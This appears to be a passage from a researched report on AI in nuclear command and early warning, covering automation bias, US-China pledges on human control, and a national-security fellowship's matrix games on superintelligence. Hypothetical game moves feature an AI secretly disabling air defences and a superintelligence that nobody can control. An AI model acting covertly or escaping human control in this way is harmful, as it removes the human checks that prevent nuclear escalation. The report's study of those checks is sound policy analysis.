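Human checking can also get worse as machines improve, because people may stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. Suppose officers correctly reject 99 of the original 100 false alarms, so that one reaches the country's leaders. If automation bias leads them to reject only 90, ten get through. A detector with a tenth as many false alarms would then only bring the number back to one. Horowitz also discussed the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people distrust a machine even when it is right. In early warning, this could lead officers to ignore a real attack.

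In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning of an American missile attack and reported a malfunction instead. He was right. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence research centre, satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds, not a missile. Petrov had very little time, and this kind of checking is harder with less. In a crisis the alarm would also be more believable. If the chance of an attack on a given day rose to one in 1,000, about half the alarms from the warning system in the example would be real, and leaders might have minutes to act on one.

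A US nuclear posture review under Obama aimed to give the president as long as possible to decide, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time*. But the administration declined to take missiles off alert, arguing that if it did, an enemy might rush to attack before they were ready again. AI could save minutes by sorting data faster, but this makes a mistake less likely only if people use the minutes to check the warning rather than act sooner.

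### The promise of human control

Most government promises have concerned the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The Japan Times (2024) reported that in May 2024 Paul Dean, an official in the State Department bureau that Stewart then led, said the United States, Britain and France had committed to total human control of nuclear weapons and urged China and Russia to do the same. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This understanding is nonbinding and did not include Russia.

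Critics generally welcome the understanding but think it covers too little. Within three weeks of the meeting, Saltini and Pan (2024) argued for going further in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI elsewhere in the system could give leaders false confidence in what they are told. A president could receive a mistaken AI assessment that missiles are on their way, choose one of three options that the same system suggested, and give the order five minutes later. This would not violate the understanding, because a human made the decision.

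The United States made a broader commitment earlier, in its 2022 nuclear posture review. According to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the review promised to keep a human in the loop at every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" covers at least some of the warning and advice that the Lima understanding leaves out. But Kimball notes that governments have no agreed definitions, and a tired officer approving a machine's conclusions could count as a human in the loop.

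### The case for using AI

Leaving AI out also has disadvantages. Herbert Lin, one of the two authors who warned about blind spots and escalation, had earlier complained in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, that most writing on the subject was negative. He said the fears were "not unfounded" but argued for weighing drawbacks against benefits while preserving human judgment. His evidence of negativity came from a chatbot search that turned up several hundred works. The search probably overstates how one-sided the debate is, because Lin left out articles by or about the US military and ignored uses in arms control, two areas where he might have found more enthusiasm.

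Paul Scharre and Michael Depp write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) that AI could improve early warning and help a country's forces survive a first strike. A government that trusts its forces to survive has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, so improving survivability could give leaders more time to decide, which faster analysis may not do. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how conflicts escalate, but thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

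These proposals are compatible with much of what the critics want. Using a model to study escalation in peacetime seems fairly safe, because analysts have months to find mistakes. Using the same model to advise a president during an attack is much riskier, and Stewart warned about this kind of move from one setting to another.

### What governments did in 2026

The United States and China made some progress this year. At a summit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,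 Bessent says*, 2026). That sounds much broader than the Lima understanding, but "involved" is weaker than "in control", and neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Governments find it easy to disavow a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but they have made no formal commitment to renounce one, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The conference held every five years on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty also ended in May without an agreed outcome. The Trump administration hasn't rescinded the declaration on military AI that Stewart promoted, but its own AI policy doesn't cover nuclear command, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's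 *The Algorithm and the Bomb*.

Outside government, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) urges every nuclear-armed country to review its systems for dangers that AI may introduce. Kimball also wants independent audits, regular reports from military officials, and automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A country can do much of this alone, which is a big advantage while relations between the nuclear powers are poor.

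A treaty would be harder. Stewart said in 2024 that she supported an eventual binding agreement on military AI, but that governments hadn't even agreed on what AI was, and that the technology was changing fast enough that the text could quickly become outdated. Perry World House thinks people often overstate the problem of fast-changing technology, because militaries take years to absorb it. That is probably right for NC3. Negotiators also don't need to define all of AI to agree, for example, that two independent sensors must confirm an attack before a warning reaches a president.

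## Preparing national security professionals for advanced AI

Most of CSR's known work on advanced AI consists of training people who might one day negotiate such agreements or advise a president in a crisis. The Converging Risks Lab runs the "AGI and National Security Convergence Project" with FLI. According to the call for applicants on MyCVCreator, the lab contributes its experience of teaching security leaders through exercises, and FLI contributes its commitment to educating policymakers about AGI. They want to help decision-makers "future-proof national security against the potential perils of AGI" while making the most of its promise.

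Both organisations already used the word "convergence", but differently. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence*, it means AI making biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats worse. The lab works on any risks that cross fields, with or without AI.

### The fellowship

The project's main known activity is a part-time fellowship that CSR scheduled for November 2025 to July 2026. Only US citizens could apply. CSR wanted mid-career applicants, loosely defined as those with ten or more years of professional or advanced academic experience, and gave priority to those living near Washington. Applicants could come from diplomacy, defence, law, science, Congress or any level of government. They didn't need to know much about AI, since the fellowship was partly for people who needed to catch up because AI had begun to affect their fields.

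The programme was to open with a scenario exercise on 13 November, four days before the first class. Six 90-minute classes would follow, roughly one a month and half of them online, with set readings, guest speakers and open debates. CSR planned a second scenario exercise for May and a final day in July with two matrix games about how conflicts might escalate when they involve superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and the military use of AI.

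The classes total only nine hours, so the fellows would have to do much of their learning through the readings and exercises. Because CSR held an exercise before the first class, its staff could measure that learning by comparing the fellows' decisions in November with those in May, if the two scenarios were similar enough. The comparison would be rough, because people get better at exercises by doing them. CSR doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

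### How a matrix game works

In a matrix game, players describe what they want to do, what effect it should have, and why it would work, whereas most board games have fixed rules for what each piece can do. Other players can give reasons the action would fail. An umpire weighs the arguments and decides what happens, and the result becomes part of the story for the next move.

Some umpires decide outright whether a move succeeds, while others roll dice, so that a good argument makes success likely but not certain. In a common version, a move succeeds if two dice add up to at least seven. The umpire adds one to the roll for each strong reason in favour and subtracts one for each strong reason against. An evenly argued move succeeds 58 percent of the time.

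Suppose the American team says its new AI system will secretly disable a rival's air defences. It argues that the system has already found flaws in similar software, and that a superintelligence could find a way in that no human would think of. The rival's team replies that the network has no connection to the internet, and that its operators would notice any interference. An umpire who accepts only the American team's two reasons adds two, which gives the move an 83 percent chance of success, while one who accepts only the rival's two reasons subtracts two, which gives it a 28 percent chance.

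The difference grows as moves build on each other. If the American plan needs three such moves to succeed in a row, it works about 58 percent of the time under the first umpire and about 2 percent under the second. An umpire judging a conventional battle can draw on history and officers' experience. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence, so the result may mainly reflect what the umpire already believed about it.

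Matrix games are therefore a poor way to estimate how likely a war is, and two games are a very small sample. If players escalated to war in 30 percent of all such games, two games in a row would still end without war about half the time. A game that starts from an escalation scenario also can't show whether superintelligence would cause the crisis.

Games help expose assumptions. A player has to explain why a threat would work, and an opponent can challenge the weakest step in the argument. A team may discover that it had no plan for an AI system that behaves unexpectedly, or that its members disagree about who could order a shutdown. Players can learn this even if the scenario never happens. But they have nothing real at stake, so their calm during a game is weak evidence of how they would behave in a crisis.

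Other organisations have run similar exercises. *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players act as governments and technology companies in a race to advanced AI, began in 2018 as unstructured role-play and gained formal rules the next year. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) discusses the game's limits as a wargame. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, worked on AI scenarios with Canada's Privy Council Office in 2025, according to its *AI National Security Scenarios*.

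### Who took part

CSR does not appear to have published a list of the fellows. Michelle Parker may be one. *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, a page from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls her a "Fellow in AI and National Security" at CSR. Parker is a former Foreign Service officer who led digital strategy at the US Agency for International Development and now directs AI work at NetHope, which serves humanitarian organisations. She fits the description of the ideal candidate well, but her biography doesn't name the programme, and CSR may use the title for other posts.

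The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank that works on AI and nuclear risk, has been more open about who takes part in a similar programme. IST's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) introduces the first group. Its 26 members, chosen from more than 100 applicants, include military personnel and staff of civilian agencies and national laboratories. Some of CSR's fellows may hold jobs that make publicity awkward, but even a total and a breakdown by employer would show whether the project reaches serving officials.

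No reports from the exercises seem to be public either, which is less surprising because CSR asked the fellows to learn and to form a professional community, and did not require them to write anything. In the call, CSR mentioned possible later rounds open to people from other countries, but it does not seem to have announced one.

### Baxter's warning about officials' judgement

Caroline Baxter has directed the Converging Risks Lab, including its work on AI and national security and on how AI affects human cognition, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Caroline Baxter*. Her Just Security author page, *Caroline Baxter*, also lists her as the lab's director. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI & Global Risk Capitol Hill Forum*, the programme for a May 2026 event in Washington, lists her as a senior adviser at the Center for Climate and Security, so she may since have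 changed jobs. From 2021 to 2024 she was in charge of Pentagon policy on military education and training.

Officials already use generative AI tools such as chatbots, and in Just Security's *AI's Hidden National Security Cost* (2025), she argued that regular use may weaken the critical thinking on which national security depends. She drew on her time at the Pentagon, where she could have 13 meetings between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Often she could only read the papers while walking to the next meeting, so she had to judge quickly using what she already knew.

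Baxter thinks the problem will grow because the government is adopting these tools, and future recruits will have used them since kindergarten. She cites three studies as evidence of harm. In the first, office workers using generative AI shifted their effort from gathering information and solving problems to checking and combining its output. They also found it harder to recognise when a task needed critical thinking. The second found weaker connections between brain regions when people wrote with AI than when they wrote alone. The third suggested that continuous exposure to AI might "deskill" endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera.

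The first two studies, as Baxter describes them, mostly concern what people do while they use AI. Someone who thinks less about a routine memo may still be able to think hard about a crisis. The first study's researchers argued that skills fade without practice, so people who give AI all the easy tasks may be unprepared for a difficult one. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about the long run. The endoscopy study addresses lost skill more directly, although spotting something on a screen is different from judging a rival government's intentions. Baxter called the endoscopy study "niche" and noted that the second study had not been peer reviewed.

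She accepts that AI can speed up research, help with drafting and training, and make expertise available at any hour, and she does not want officials to avoid it. She proposes a standard school curriculum on AI, clearer decisions about where AI should and shouldn't be used, and rules for developing and spreading the tools. She also wants the government to work out which skills people can safely lose. This last proposal is probably the hardest, as she says, because a skill that looks dispensable, such as summarising a long report, may also be how junior analysts learn to think.

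Kevin Cutright, a retired army officer who taught philosophy at West Point, also studies how generative AI affects thinking in national security. According to his biography on the IAPS page, his work at CSR focuses on how AI should "most often support, not supplant, human judgment". In earlier scholarship combining military ethics with cognitive science, he argued that empathy, properly understood, strengthens critical reasoning and is essential to sound judgement under pressure. If he is right, an official who lets a model summarise an adversary's position may judge it less well, having made less effort to imagine how the adversary sees things. The phrase "most often" allows for exceptions, but it is hard to decide which tasks they should include.

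### The case for using the tools more

Officials who avoid AI may also become worse at their jobs. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in May 2025, one speaker warned that people who don't know how to use AI won't be able to apply it in intelligence work, and contrasted American doubts about it with China's effort to teach it to six-year-olds. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how, "in a perfect world", AI could take over technical detail and leave people more time for strategic choices, including whether an attack would be legal. Its title refers to the risk that people may leave the thinking to AI too.

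Military educators have had much the same argument. Woessner (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence in Professional Military Education*, wants teachers to make sure that AI doesn't replace students' progress in reading, writing and critical thinking. Jim Lacey counters that officers' courses aren't "grade school" and that the students can already read and write. Hoffman (2026), in *AI and Critical Thinking*, worries that the next generation may become officers with less developed critical thinking because they relied on AI as undergraduates.

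Lacey's reply is strongest for people who learned their trade before chatbots, as CSR's mid-career fellows did. It doesn't address the concern about Hoffman's undergraduates, who may never acquire the skill. The endoscopy study, if it holds up, also weakens Lacey's reply, because endoscopists are trained professionals too.

AI could well improve an analyst's work today while making the analyst less able to work without it. An analyst who writes 100 assessments a year and uses AI for 95 of them has only five chances to practise alone. This lack of practice matters most in a crisis, when the system may be unavailable or give a wrong answer that somebody has to notice. Automation bias, which can let false nuclear alarms through, is a slightly different problem because it can affect people who are able to check the system's output but don't.

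To measure the loss, researchers could have one group of analysts use AI for a year while a similar group worked without it, then test everyone both with and without AI. As Baxter describes them, none of the studies she cites did this with national security staff. Agencies could also set regular tasks that people must do unaided, as pilots practise flying by hand. Small Wars Journal (2026) suggests thorough training on language models as a remedy. This should help people catch errors but won't by itself preserve skills they no longer use. A matrix game may preserve those skills better, as long as the players have to build their arguments themselves.

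### Whether the fellows hear other views

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wants much stricter limits on advanced AI than most governments do. Its *Our work* page includes a statement against unsafe superintelligence, a national advertising campaign for regulation, and an essay by its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, on why and how to "close the gates" to AGI. FLI also made a short film in which the military builds AI into nuclear command, with terrifying results. CSR's July games dealt with a similar subject.

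FLI also tries to influence the kind of people who could join the fellowship. Its AI and national security lead in Washington runs both its grantmaking and its work with the federal government on the subject, according to the Future of Life Institute's page *Hamza Chaudhry*. FLI also supports a survey of security officials' views on AGI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) announced the survey the day after CSR's application deadline. IST acknowledged FLI's "support", whereas CSR's call for applications mentions only a partnership.

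CSR promised "open debates" and scenarios with different plausible futures, and the project's stated aim includes AGI's benefits. This suggests that the fellowship was not meant as a campaign. But CSR's call lists no readings or speakers, so outsiders can't tell how much time the fellows spent on arguments that FLI would reject.

Jim Mitre of the research institute RAND discussed AGI's strategic advantages alongside its dangers in SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, thinks it is a strategic error to rely on a future "messianic" AGI and neglect today's uneven but real breakthroughs, according to ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. His view is an objection to any course built around AGI, although CSR's course also covered the military use of AI more generally.

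*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) is more hostile. It accuses AI companies and safety organisations of using a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks to replace established safety methods. It argues that militaries therefore adopt AI faster and with lower safety standards. FLI would presumably reject the accusation, since it campaigns against the race, but officials deciding whether to buy an AI system should know about it.

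FLI's work with another partner, the Federation of American Scientists, is mildly reassuring because it has included people from the AI industry. The Federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) says the two organisations brought together experts from universities, companies and government for a roundtable. The listed participants in their May 2026 forum included the head of the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI companies.

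The July games may have tested the fellowship's openness to different views more than any reading list did. If a scenario began with a superintelligence that nobody could control, players could debate how to respond but hardly whether such a system was likely. A fairer game would let one team argue that the system was weaker than its makers believed, and another that its military benefits were worth the risk.
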